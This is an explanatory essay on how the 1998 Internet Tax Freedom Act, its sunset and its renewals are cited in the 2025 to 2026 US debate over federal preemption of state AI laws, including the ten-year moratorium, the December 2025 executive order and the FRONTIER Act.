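# What the internet tax moratorium's history predicts for preempting state AI rules

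## The 1998 internet tax ban and why it is cited in the AI debate

The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a United States federal law that stops states, counties and cities from taxing internet access and from taxing online sales more harshly than similar offline sales. Congress passed it in October 1998 as a three-year measure, kept renewing it, and made it permanent in 2016. Since 2024, people have cited it in the debate over whether Congress should stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of that idea treat the tax ban as a model, while opponents reply that banning certain taxes has little in common with banning the regulation of a whole technology. The law's history also suggests that a temporary ban on enforcing state AI laws could become permanent.

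Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state or local law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks valid federal law above state law. Congress often preempts by writing its own rule. States may set stricter rules if the federal rule is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. Congress can also forbid states to act without creating a federal rule, as it did in the 1998 Act, which did not replace the state taxes with a federal internet tax.

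Congress softened the ban with a sunset, a date on which the law would expire unless Congress renewed it. It also added a grandfather clause, which exempted state laws already in force when the ban began. The clause initially protected thirteen states, according to *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, an April 2016 briefing from the Congressional Research Service. Those states could keep taxing internet access, but the others could not start.

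### What Congress banned

The Act's core provision bars any state or "political subdivision" (a county, city or other local government) from imposing taxes on internet access or "multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce".

The Act bars states from taxing internet access. Without it, a state with a 6% sales tax could add $3.60 a month, or $43.20 a year, to a household's $60 monthly bill. The state also cannot get around the ban by charging the provider instead of the customer. When a provider sells internet and telephone service for one price, the internet share stays exempt only if the provider can reasonably separate it out. The Multistate Tax Commission's *White Paper Section on Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2026), a draft guide for state tax officials, notes that the ban does not cover taxes on the provider's net income or property value. The ban also does not cover a fee for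 a specific service, because the Act defines a tax as a charge imposed to raise revenue.

The ban on discriminatory taxes covers far more commerce than the ban on taxing internet access, but it leaves states much more freedom. For example, a state cannot charge 6% tax ($1.20) on a $20 novel ordered from a website if it doesn't tax the same novel in a bookshop. It can tax both sales, neither, or only the bookshop's, since the ban protects only online sales.

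A state can break the rule by charging different rates or by putting the duty to collect tax on different people. The Multistate Tax Commission gives the example of a state that requires online boat dealers, but not showroom dealers, to collect sales tax. A state also may not create a special class of online service providers in order to tax them at a higher rate than offline providers of similar information. It may, however, treat two online products differently. For example, the Act allows a state to tax fictional e-books and exempt educational ones if readers buy both over the internet.

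A multiple tax arises when two states, or two localities in different states, tax the same online transaction and neither gives credit for what the buyer has already paid. If someone downloads a $100 program, and the seller's state charges 5% while the buyer's state charges 6%, the buyer pays $11 in tax. If the buyer's state credits the first $5 and collects only the remaining dollar, the total is $6, which is legal. A state and a county and city within it may each add their own sales tax without any credit, as they do for purchases in a shop.

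### What Congress left alone

The 1998 Act restricted taxes but did not stop states from regulating the internet, including online fraud, privacy and consumer contracts. Congress also explicitly preserved state taxing power outside the banned categories. A sales tax that applied equally to online and offline purchases was legal in 1998 and has remained so.

Early online shoppers often paid no sales tax mainly because of a Supreme Court decision, not the Act. In *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), a case about a mail-order office supplier, the Court held that a state could make a seller collect its tax only if the seller had a physical presence there. If a shopper in Ohio bought a camera from a website whose only premises were in Oregon, Ohio could still tax the purchase but could not make the website collect the money. The shopper was supposed to calculate the tax and send it to the state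 as a "use tax", the counterpart of sales tax for goods bought from elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service notes that compliance was low.

In 2018, the Supreme Court dropped the physical-presence rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, and states began requiring out-of-state websites to collect sales tax. The 1998 Act did not change, so many more shoppers paid sales tax on online purchases while their internet bills stayed free of it. This is good evidence that separate rules had governed the two.

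The Act did contribute marginally to untaxed online shopping. In defining a discriminatory tax, Congress listed some uses of out-of-state computer servers that could not, on their own, allow a state to make a distant seller collect its tax. Some retailers set up separate dot-com subsidiaries and claimed that these provisions freed them from collecting tax, which critics called an abuse of the definition.

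Congress exempted only internet access charges from state tax and barred discriminatory taxes on other online commerce. Anyone who believes it exempted all online commerce will see a broad ban on state AI rules as following that precedent.

### Three years to study the question

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021), the Senate's 1998 report on the bill justified federal action by describing online transactions as "inherently interstate in nature" and said the aim was to help develop "a fair and uniform taxing scheme". Senators feared that a patchwork of unpredictable, heavy state and local taxes aimed only at the internet would slow its growth.

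The ban was supposed to allow time for that scheme. In the same law, Congress set up an Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce, with members from federal, state and local government and from business and consumer groups, and gave it 18 months to study internet taxation and report. That would have left Congress about 18 months to act on the report before the three-year ban ended and the states got their powers back.

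Congress chose three years over shorter and longer pauses. The Senate Finance Committee had approved a version in July 1998 that would have ended two years after enactment. The text in the Congressional Record (1998) for October 7 has the longer term, running from October 1, 1998 until three years after the bill became law. The bill became law on October 21, so the first term ended on October 21, 2001, the date that the tax professor Annette Nellen gives in *Internet Tax Moratorium Update* (2004). Congress put the Act inside a must-pass bill, a measure, usually for government funding, that it can hardly let fail, so members attach other provisions to it. Journal of Accountancy's *Bill Prevents Internet Taxes* (1999) placed the ban almost halfway through a spending bill of roughly 4,000 pages.

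Congress extended the ban in 2001, let it lapse in November 2003, revived it in 2004 and extended it for seven years in 2007. Five more extensions followed in 2014 and 2015, one of them for eleven days, bringing the total to eight renewals. On February 24, 2016, Congress made the ban permanent and gave the states that still relied on the grandfather clause until June 30, 2020, to stop taxing internet access.

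### The Act as a model

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, brought the Act into the AI debate in May 2024. He counted more than 700 AI proposals in Congress and the state legislatures, and he wanted Congress to declare a "learning period" moratorium on them. The moratorium would rule out a new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing of AI systems and open-ended liability for algorithms, and federal law would preempt state and local rules that got in the way of a national market. He argued that the pause would give companies breathing space and policymakers time to find out which problems were real.

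He offered several precedents and said they had worked "to varying effect". The Telecommunications Act of 1996 told federal and state regulators to hold back in certain cases, but he believed the Federal Communications Commission mostly ignored the instruction. He thought temporary bans had done better, citing the 1998 Act and a 2004 law that restrained federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. He gave no figures for what the tax ban had achieved. His evidence was that Congress had passed it to contain the spread of certain taxes and later made it permanent.

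Thierer's proposal was milder than some that followed. It borrowed the 1998 Act's federal pause on state action but applied it to regulation, which the Act had never touched. He saw some of the difficulty. AI "touches almost every field", he wrote, so any preemption would need exceptions for traditional state business such as education, insurance and law enforcement. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply. The learning period would also restrain the federal government, whereas the tax ban bound only states and localities. He did not specify how many years it would last.

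Others soon cited the precedent. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) used it that September to argue that Congress could and should override California's AI legislation, noting that the tax ban was originally set for three years and later became permanent. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, put the idea to a House working group on April 3. Five weeks later, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made it part of his case.

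In his opening statement at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) hearing, Cruz credited the Congress of 1998 with "a 10-year Internet tax moratorium" that kept state laws from breaking up the online market. The term was actually three years. The error matters because at the end of the same hearing Cruz asked four technology executives whether they would support "a 10-year learning period" on state AI regulation, and a ten-year precedent would have made that proposal look ordinary. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied, "I'm not sure what a 10-year learning period means", though he liked the sound of a single, light federal approach.

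Days later, House Republicans released the 2025 AI moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (later shortened to five). In the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer says he had suggested the idea, drawing on the 1998 Act, but had written none of the text Congress was considering. He still praised the proposal, and he cited the Act and its permanence again in testimony to the House that May.

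By June the tax ban had become a standard argument for the bill. Americans for Tax Reform, Grover Norquist's anti-tax group, wrote that AI is interstate commerce and that "Congress should preempt its regulation like they did internet taxes". The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, published *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), in which its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, argued that a pause on state AI rules "emulates a proven strategy". He credited the tax ban with tens of billions of dollars in added output, an estimate that depends on how much a small tax would have cut internet subscriptions.

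The 1998 Act doesn't fully support Wagener's conclusion that "pausing state-level taxation and regulation" is beneficial when a technology of this kind arrives, because the Act paused only taxation. Even if his growth estimate is exactly right, it measures only the effect of not charging a tax. A state law that requires an AI company to test a hiring tool for bias raises costs, as a tax does, but it may also protect job applicants, which a tax exemption does not do. The 1998 experience can't be used to estimate how large that benefit is.

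Cruz kept making the comparison after the Senate removed the AI moratorium from the budget bill in July 2025. In an op-ed that September, *Will AI's Future be American?*, he called the 1990s approach "a playbook that works" and listed the preemption of state taxes first among its elements. CCIA also still wants a national rule. Its president, Matt Schruers, was still leading the industry side of the fight at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

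### The Act as a mismatch

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, wrote the most careful reply, *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, published on the website Tech Policy Press in May 2025. She calls the precedent "inapt" for reasons of power, scope and time.

She accepts that online sales in 1998 had a strong claim to be interstate business, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, but plenty of AI does not. For example, it is hard to find anything interstate about AI teaching products that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. The 1998 ban covered taxes, which are well defined, while the House text covered all regulation of AI and of "automated decision systems", a term so broad that she thinks it might include a city's data-based method for choosing which buildings to inspect. The 1998 ban was also set for three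 years, a plausible period for learning something, while the House text set ten, which is "virtually forever in AI time".

The scope argument is the strongest of these, and Thierer had partly conceded it a year earlier when he allowed that states must keep authority over some fields. The argument about power does less to distinguish the two bans than it seems to. Goodman doubts that even a narrow ban modeled on the 1998 one would be constitutionally safe today, because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may not simply forbid state legislatures to authorize something, in that case sports betting. Scholars disagree about how far that ruling goes. The Congressional Research Service describes a narrower reading, under which a court could uphold the 1998 Act because it gives private parties a right to be free of particular taxes. That reading is not specific to taxes,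 so if it saves the tax ban, it might also help an AI ban, at least for AI products that cross state lines.

Goodman also objects that the House moratorium was not really preemption, since Congress had written no AI rules for the state laws to give way to. By that test the 1998 Act would not be preemption either, yet tax lawyers routinely call it preemption. Her summary of the Act is too broad as well. She calls it a ban on state and local taxes on "internet transactions", the same words used in the news report about Thierer. A supporter's account and an opponent's account therefore make the same mistake, which weakens her case because the Act was even narrower than she says.

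*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a November 2025 report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes a similar argument. It contrasts the AI proposal with the Act, which addressed "a well-defined activity, taxation, with explicit guidelines and a sunset provision", and prefers a federal floor of protections that states could build on. The point about taxation holds, but the sunset does not distinguish the two cases very well, because the AI moratorium also had an end date and the two differed there only in length. The sunset is also a little odd to praise in 2025, since Congress had abolished it nine years earlier.

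### The Act as a warning

The third way to use the precedent is to treat the tax ban as evidence that temporary federal bans tend to last, an argument based entirely on that sunset. Goodman hints at this when she writes that the 1998 ban was short "(at least initially)", but she does not develop the thought. The dates support the argument, since Congress set the ban to last three years, and twenty-eight years later the states still cannot tax internet access.

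Supporters have done more than opponents to publicize the fact behind the warning, that the internet tax ban became permanent. Thierer puts the words "made permanent in 2016" next to the Act's name, and the Washington Times piece makes the same point. They count this in the ban's favor, since Congress tried the ban and liked it enough to keep it. But it is also a reason for a state legislator who is considering a short ban on state AI rules to doubt that the ban will be short.

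The warning is weaker if the tax ban lasted for good reasons. Perhaps Congress kept it because it cost little, was popular and did its job. Politicians have never found it easy to defend taxing people's internet bills. If that is why the ban survived, a ban on state AI rules that left visible harms unaddressed might not last in the same way. But if the tax ban survived because its renewals were slipped into spending bills that Congress had to pass, its popularity matters much less and the warning applies more strongly to AI.

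### Whether a ban passes and whether it ends

These disputes involve two predictions that people often confuse. One is whether Congress will pass an override of state AI laws, and the other is whether an override with an end date would actually end then. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone sees a one-in-four chance that Congress passes a three-year override, and a two-in-three chance that such an override, once passed, would last longer than three years. The chance of a long-lasting override is then one in six. That person could be relaxed about whether an override will pass but alarmed about how long it would last, and would be wrong to substitute one estimate for the other.

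The 1998 Act is a better guide to whether a temporary ban ends than to whether an AI override passes. Congress had a chance to let the ban lapse at each of its many deadlines. But the eight renewals are not eight independent pieces of evidence, because they all involved one law, the same policy and many of the same interest groups. The Act is a poorer guide to passage partly because people cite it as a precedent because it passed. They don't cite proposals to restrain the states that died in committee, so a list of precedents will always make passage look easier than it is.

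The 1998 Act shows the kind of ban Congress was once willing to accept. It was set to last three years, covered only certain taxes, exempted states that had moved first, and created a commission to study the question. The 2025 AI moratorium was longer and broader and would have reached state laws already in force, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. The contrast suggests that these differences may have mattered, but the Center for American Progress, which opposed the proposal, cautions against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to the idea. Its report blames the way the drafters bent the text to fit the rules for budget bills. A later draft resembles the 1998 Act in at least one respect. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that covers state laws on AI development and lasts three years, the same as the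 tax ban's first term.

A shorter term is an obvious way to win votes, but it wins over doubtful legislators only if they believe the override will end on time. Even supporters of the ten-year version spoke as if it would end early. "No one wants this to go on for ten years," Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the House committee in May 2025, according to Hendrix. He expected Congress to write a national AI framework in the meantime, much as senators in 1998 hoped for a uniform tax scheme. If state officials conclude from the tax ban that a three-year override would be extended indefinitely, they have reason to fight it almost as hard as a permanent one, which makes it less likely to pass.

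## Federal proposals to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Between May 2025 and December 2026, members of Congress repeatedly drafted measures to override state AI laws, but Congress passed none of them. Like the 1998 Act, the 2025 texts would have stopped states from acting without setting a federal rule instead. The main 2026 texts are narrower and include federal safety rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. This makes them a different kind of law from the tax ban, even though one has the same three-year term.

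### Ten years with nothing in its place

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the 2025 AI moratorium on May 12, 2025, in its section of a budget bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws. The ban on enforcement would also have covered laws already in force, since the text had no grandfather clause.

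The exceptions mostly protected laws that helped AI companies or treated them like other companies. A state could enforce a law whose main purpose was to remove barriers to AI, such as one that speeds up permits. It could also apply a general law to AI if it applied the same requirement to other software doing a comparable job. Before the full House voted, the drafters added an exception for laws that carry criminal penalties.

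The ban probably covered taxes as well, although its main sentence did not mention them. The tax lawyers Friedman and Capouet (2025) infer this from an exception in *A preemption of state taxes on AI?*. The text never defined "regulating", but it exempted a tax that a state "imposed in the same manner" on comparable systems without AI. That exemption would be unnecessary unless the ban covered other taxes. They also compare the provision to the 1998 Act's ban on discriminatory taxes, though the definitions differ.

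The House text would have allowed a state to apply a 6% sales tax on all software subscriptions to an AI chatbot, adding $1.20 to a $20 monthly bill, but not to impose that tax on chatbots alone. The 1998 Act requires a similar comparison between products, but an easier one, since a novel sold online has an obvious equivalent in a bookshop. It is harder to say which non-AI product does the job of a chatbot. The House text had no counterpart to the Act's ban on taxing internet access, so its closest parallel to the Act was the side clause against taxing AI differently.

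No federal rule would have replaced the state laws. The program containing the moratorium funded upgrades to the federal government's computer systems and put no duties on AI companies. The House passed the whole budget bill, including the moratorium, on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

### A condition on broadband money

Senators planned to pass the budget bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. A Senate rule, the Byrd Rule, keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of reconciliation bills, and a plain ban on state AI laws neither raises nor spends money. The Senate version therefore attached the ban to a federal grant. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that pays states to extend high-speed internet, and barred the states that qualified from enforcing their AI laws. It kept the ten-year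 term, and its exceptions broadly followed the House's.

In principle, a state could have refused the money and kept its AI laws, but how hard that would have been depended on how much money was at stake. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the wording most likely covered all $42.45 billion in the broadband program, about 85 times the new funding, though they did not think a court was certain to read it that way. A state could have given up its share of the new money fairly easily, but if the whole program was at stake, a state with an AI law would have had to choose between that law and broadband grants it already expected.

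Their other objection was that private companies could enforce the ban. The Senate text was phrased as a flat prohibition that did not mention the Commerce Department, which runs the grants. Courts have allowed private parties to use similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act to block state rules. An AI company could therefore have asked a federal judge to declare a state law unenforceable before the state sued, or raised the ban as a defense afterward. Arnold and Bullock thought this broke the Byrd Rule, because a lawsuit between a company and a state is not a condition of a federal grant. They suggested making the loss of the new money the only penalty.

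That fix would have taken the Senate text further from the 1998 Act, which does not pay states to comply and gives private parties a right to be free of the banned taxes. If the only penalty had been lost money, a company would have had no federal protection from an AI law in a state that had declined the grant. As written, though, the text worked much like a direct ban once a state was covered.

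### Five years, then 99 to 1

On June 30, 2025, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, announced a compromise. Blackburn had objected that the ban would disable her state's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from misuse by AI, as well as laws against child sexual abuse material. The new text cut the term from ten years to five and exempted laws protecting children, artists and workers and laws against identity theft, according to the consumer group Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025).

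The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2025), pointed out that the exceptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI or algorithmic decision systems. For example, if a state law let a singer sue a company whose software copies her voice, the company might have to screen every request its users make. It could then argue that the expense was an undue burden and that the exception did not apply. The laws with the most effect on AI companies would therefore have been the most likely to lose their protection.

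Blackburn abandoned the deal within hours. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The budget bill became law on July 4 without it. Cruz kept campaigning for an override, which is one more reason not to read the vote as a rejection of any federal override. The vote does show that a ban with no federal rule and poorly trusted exceptions lost even its sponsor's vote once the compromise failed.

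Supporters tried again within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill. Using a must-pass bill failed this time, and the final version did not include the language.

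### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order aimed at state AI laws on December 11, 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, because it only instructs federal officials. Trump's order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some leftover BEAD money from the states that had them, which brought back the broadband condition in a smaller form. It also asked officials to draft a national law that would override state AI laws, but not otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state government's own use of AI.

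The order has no end date and does not replace state laws with a federal rule. Its main weakness is that the task force has little federal law to rely on. A court can strike down a state AI law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but Congress has not passed a statute that would create an obvious conflict. The task force therefore has to make more general claims, such as that a state law places too great a burden on interstate commerce.

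ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to. The attorney general had set up the task force in January, and by October the leading court fight was over Colorado's AI law, which *Who gets to regulate AI?*, from the explainer site Addicting Info, treats as the test case. The order may still have made some legislators more cautious, and a victory over Colorado could influence decisions in other states. But the order has not invalidated a whole category of new state laws without anyone having to win a lawsuit against each one first, as the 1998 Act did the day it took effect.

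### Three years, with federal safety rules

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traces a shift in Washington's debate over AI to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented cyber capabilities. Until then, he writes, the Trump administration had dismissed national security risks from AI and mainly tried to preempt state safety laws. In June the president signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced new models. Days later, on June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft with two other members from each party.

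Trahan's involvement was a surprise because in May 2025, after the House committee approved the ten-year ban, she had called it "an unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry" (Trahan, 2025). Her own draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also bans some state AI laws, but it bans fewer of them for less time and replaces some with federal duties.

The draft forbids a state to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means the work done before release: setting training goals, training and adjusting the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could not tell a company how to test a model before release, but they could require a hospital to tell patients that a chatbot is answering them. A company that substantially retrains someone else's model counts as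 the developer of the new version. So if the hospital substantially retrained the chatbot's model on its own records, a state could not specifically regulate that retraining, but it could still regulate how the hospital used the new version.

The draft would leave general laws in place, along with ordinary lawsuits such as product liability claims. It has no grandfather clause, and the words "continue in effect" show that the drafters meant to cover existing laws. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the draft would "federalize" the main state safety laws for advanced AI, which are California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB315. The office says it would instead preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated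 images, audio and video.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In both cases the state law stops applying, but what replaces it differs.

The draft would replace the state safety laws with substantial federal requirements. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The draft defines these risks by scale, for example more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have to report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. They would also have to hire a licensed private auditor.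 Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government. A center within the Commerce Department would run the system, and its annual funding would rise from $15 million to $100 million.

The draft would replace the other California laws with mostly voluntary measures. The sponsors objected that the training-data law applied to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies, and the draft would leave most of those smaller developers with no equivalent duty. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary standards for marking AI-generated content. The draft therefore sets a federal ceiling on safety rules for the largest developers. Elsewhere it comes close to the 1998 model, a ban on state action with no binding federal rule in its place.

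The ban ends three years after enactment unless Congress renews it. Trahan's office says the deadline would force Congress "to remain engaged", and the tax ban's first term was limited for a similar reason. But the federal audit rules end on the same day, and pairing them with the ban makes it fairer while it lasts but harder to end. Letting the tax ban lapse would have returned a taxing power to the states without ending any federal protection, whereas letting this law lapse would also end the audits of the most powerful AI developers. Congress could renew the audits alone, but members who wanted to keep them could easily end up voting for a bill that renewed both.

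Critics objected mainly to how much state law the draft would displace. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock's objection was more limited and is harder to dismiss, because he called the draft the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed. But he thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written, and he wanted Congress to fix and pass it.

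### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, 2026, the same six sponsors introduced H.R. 9925, a bill with a narrower ban (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A release from Trahan, reposted by Capitol Releases, describes it as an updated version of part of the June draft, revised after feedback.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives text, bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas connected with catastrophic harm: telling the public or officials about risks and safety tests, outside audits, and incident reporting. A state could therefore regulate other parts of development, which the June draft would have blocked because it covered everything that happens before a model's release. The training-data law now seems to fall outside the ban if it requires only a general summary with no link to catastrophic risk.

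Under the bill, states can still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. The exception for minors is much firmer than the one in the Blackburn-Cruz text because it has no "undue burden" test. It covers age checks, parental controls and content that promotes self-harm, among other things.

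The word "new" is less clear, but the sponsors apparently meant obligations that go beyond the federal duties. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the bill gives the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as examples of what the clause is "aimed at". Those laws would survive if "new" covered only obligations that states adopt after the bill becomes law.

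The federal rules are stricter than those in June. They rise with the size of the company:

| Who is covered | Main federal duty |
|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a safety report for each new model and report serious incidents |
| A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a risk plan, with a yearly independent check |
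| A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also keep a licensed outside assessor, which must report at least every six months |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding again that the danger remained. A company that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

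In some respects, the bill's ban on state laws covers more than its federal duties do. The bill defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, and its ban on state incident-reporting laws covers "an AI model" of any size. But it requires federal incident reports only for models above the 10^26 threshold. If a smaller company's model weights, the numbers that make the model work, were stolen, the bill would not require a federal report, and a state could not pass a new law requiring AI developers in particular to report such thefts. The state could still rely on a general law that required all companies to report stolen data. This gap is small compared with the 2025 moratorium, but within it states lose a power and no federal rule replaces it.

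The bill would also have reversed the usual placement of deadlines, because its emergency orders against companies expire within weeks while its section restraining the states has no sunset. Between June and July the sponsors narrowed the ban and dropped its end date. A state official who expected Congress to extend any sunset, as it did with the tax ban, may prefer that trade, because a narrower ban helps the states from the first day. An official who trusted Congress to let the ban expire would lose more from the trade. Supporters could also defend the missing sunset by arguing that a permanent federal safety regime makes more sense than a temporary one. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office says the aim is a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork of state rules, and uniformity for only three years is of limited use to a company.

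LegiScan's record through early September shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced and took no further action.

### The Senate draft and the move toward floors

Senate negotiators were working on their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a September 11 Reuters report on talks between Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The draft would override state AI laws and give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, legally requiring them to design the models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

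The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted companies to work with government experts on testing. As of September 14, no text was public, so it was unclear which state laws the bill would displace or whether the override would expire. The reported talks still mark a large change in Cruz's position. In 2025 he had offered the light federal approach of the 1990s as a model, and a year later he was negotiating over whether the federal government could stop a product from reaching the market. Before the August recess, he had canceled a committee session on AI, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

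The June draft, the FRONTIER Act and, apparently, the Senate draft all set ceilings where their federal rules apply. Two proposals from November 2026, Trahan's revisions and the outline of a measure called the SAFE AI Act, would instead set floors, which keep stricter state laws in place. If the federal rule gave a developer 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could require a report within five.

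A federal floor would protect people in states that had passed no AI law without reducing protections in states that had. But a company selling in every state would still have to follow whichever rule was strictest, so a floor would do much less about the patchwork of state laws that led companies to ask for federal law. The 1998 Act does not help settle this disagreement because it set no federal minimum for states to exceed.

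### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws generally, and the 2025 executive order remains the main federal pressure on them. If the present Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends on January 3, 2027, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Until then, a year-end spending bill could in principle include an AI provision, as the 1998 spending bill included the internet tax moratorium.

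Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democratic leaders seem unlikely to return to the 2025 design, a ten-year moratorium with no federal rule. A ceiling is still possible, because some Democrats have already sponsored or negotiated one. President Trump can veto any bill they pass, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law would probably need support from both parties. Whether that law sets a floor or a ceiling therefore matters more than whether preemption lasts three years or ten.

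The table compares the 1998 Act with the main AI texts whose terms are known. It omits the November proposals, the only ones that would set a federal floor.

| Text | What states may not do | Term | Main exemptions | Federal replacement | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 Act | Tax internet access; impose multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce | Three years at first; permanent since 2016 | States already taxing access, until June 2020 | None | Ban with nothing in its place |
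| House text, May 2025 | Enforce laws regulating AI or automated decisions | Ten years | Laws that help AI; general laws that treat AI like other software; criminal laws | None | Ban with nothing in its place |
| Senate version, June 2025 | The same, for states covered by the broadband condition | Ten years | Similar to the House text | None | Funding condition with nothing in its place |
| Blackburn-Cruz text, June 2025 | The same | Five years | Laws on children, artists, workers and identity theft, if not too burdensome for AI | None | Funding condition with nothing in its place |
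| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly; federal officials can sue and withhold some grants | No end date | Child safety, data centers and state use of AI, in the national law it asks for | None so far | Pressure on states, without a ban |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Have laws specifically on developing AI models | Three years | General laws, private lawsuits, rules on released AI | Risk plans, audits and incident reports for large developers | Ceiling, with some gaps |
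| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add obligations on disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic harm | No end date | General laws, use of AI, protection of minors, state purchasing | Similar duties, plus emergency orders against dangerous models | Ceiling in those areas |

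## How a three-year ban was renewed eight times and became permanent

Almost nobody in Congress voted against the tax ban in 1998. The House passed its version on June 23 by voice vote, without dissent (Noto 1998, *Internet Tax Bills in the 105th Congress*, Congressional Research Service). House leaders thought the bill harmless enough to bring up under suspension of the rules, which limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate passed its version on October 8 by 96 votes to 2 (Senate Democrats, *Senate Roll Call Vote #00308*). President Clinton welcomed the "short-term moratorium" the same day (Clinton 1998, *Statement on Senate Action on Internet Tax Freedom Legislation*) and signed it thirteen days later as part of the year's catch-all spending law.

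### The fight over the first term

Senators fought over how long the ban should last. The first bills, which Representative Christopher Cox and Senator Ron Wyden introduced in March 1997, set no end date for the ban. Over the next sixteen months, according to Noto, successive versions limited it to eight years, then a little over five, then three and finally, in the Senate Finance Committee, two. The end date was a concession to the states.

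On October 7, 1998, Wyden and John McCain tried to extend the three-year compromise to four years. The Senate rejected the change, 45 to 52, after a debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998). The split had little to do with party. Ted Kennedy and Phil Gramm both voted for the shorter term, while Barbara Boxer and Mitch McConnell voted for the longer one.

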